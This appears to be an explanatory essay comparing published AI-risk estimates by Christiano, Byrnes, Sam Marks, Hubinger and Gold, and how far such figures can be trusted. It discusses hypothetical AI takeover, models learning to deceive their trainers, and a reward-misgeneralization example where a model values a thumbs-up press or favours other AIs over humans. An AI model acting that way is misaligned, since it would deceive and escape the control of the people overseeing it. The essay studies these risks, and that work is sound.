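Christiano's latest estimate of the chance of disaster, which combines both kinds of risk, is 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), a November 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down. He expects AI systems to speed up AI research. He also fears that companies couldn't safely pause, because their security is too weak to stop others stealing their models, and that they wouldn't notice in time if something went wrong.

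But Christiano also thinks no single current technical approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. A 10% risk of takeover within the year and at most a one in three chance of superintelligence in that time imply at least a 30% chance of takeover once superintelligence exists, assuming takeover would require it. His 2026 figure is lower than his 2023 figure, but it covers one year rather than all time, so the difference does not mean that he has become more optimistic.

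### Doubts about training that remain

*Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* shows how Christiano divided his 22% in 2023. He gave a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over. The other 7% was for a later takeover by smarter systems that those AI systems had built. He would have raised the 15% to 50% if nobody tried to prevent a takeover. He was uncertain mainly because nobody knew how models would generalize. For example, nobody knew whether a model that learns to answer easy questions honestly would also be honest about hard ones, or whether it would learn to deceive its trainers, and neither question depends on evolution.

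Byrnes's second reason for pessimism is that the optimists' evidence concerns language models, while he expects the most powerful AI to work more like a brain. Such a system would keep learning all the time, so even reading the morning newspaper would change it and cast doubt on earlier experiments. It might also have an important idea about string theory without taking in anything new, so developers who controlled everything it saw would still have little control over what it thought.

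This objection weakens the optimists' evidence but doesn't show that such systems would be hard to control. Byrnes recognizes this, and wants Belrose and Pope only to say that their essay would not apply to those systems. If future AI does resemble language models, he finds many of the optimistic and many of the pessimistic arguments plausible.

Sam Marks, an AI researcher, agreed with the optimists in a comment on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that evolution is a misleading analogy for many aspects of alignment. He also agreed that gradient descent probably makes it harder for a network to keep thoughts that don't help it score well. He gave no probability, but said he was very optimistic about language models that are not much smarter than the smartest humans. He worried about far more capable systems working where people could not easily monitor them.

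Marks imagined a model that is rewarded when people press a thumbs-up button, which they do exactly when they are happy with an answer. The model might come to value their happiness or the button press, and once it knows about the button, neither goal is obviously simpler. It could come to value the button press only after becoming capable enough to know that the button exists, so the problem might appear suddenly as models become more capable. He also suspected that people learn to care about one another partly by living among others of similar ability. If the same holds for AI, systems that deal mostly with each other might come to care about each other more than about us.

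Unlike worries about competition, these are reasons to expect misgeneralized goals, and the thumbs-up example has the same structure as the red-door maze. Marks reached these reasons after accepting much of the case against the evolution analogy.

### Hubinger's estimate

On 8 September 2026, Evan Hubinger wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic and was first author on the 2019 paper that introduced mesa-optimizers. His colleague Jacob Coxon had just resigned with a warning about superintelligence.

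Hubinger explained his estimate by saying that Anthropic had not solved how to align a superintelligence and was not clearly on course to do so, according to *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, from the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost. He considered the risk from current models low and was worried about AI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, describes the estimate as applying to a future without proper safeguards.

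Evolution is not among these reasons. Hubinger also doesn't think that today's models already show the failure he fears. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), posted as evhub, he called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He thought it would be a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, or those of a typical human. A short public statement can't reveal everything behind his estimate, and the 2019 paper did use evolution as an illustration. But people can assess the reasons he gave without taking a view on natural selection.

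### How much the numbers can show

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects to giving any probability. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one, but the public may still mistake a figure from Anthropic's head of alignment science for an expert measurement.

Christiano also cautioned that readers should treat his 2023 figures as having half a significant figure, and said that on different days he might answer the same question with 33%, 50% or 66%. Another participant in the discussion of those figures had reached similar ones and guessed that the resemblance mostly showed how uninformative such numbers are.

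The table also covers only a handful of writers who chose to publish their views, often in the middle of an argument. Their estimates show that rejecting the analogy does not commit anyone to a particular level of risk, but they don't establish what that level should be. An average would have no clear meaning because the estimates are for different events. Christiano, for instance, gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, but an 11% chance of a takeover that kills most people within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. Comparing his 22% directly with someone else's estimate of extinction would exaggerate how far apart the two were.
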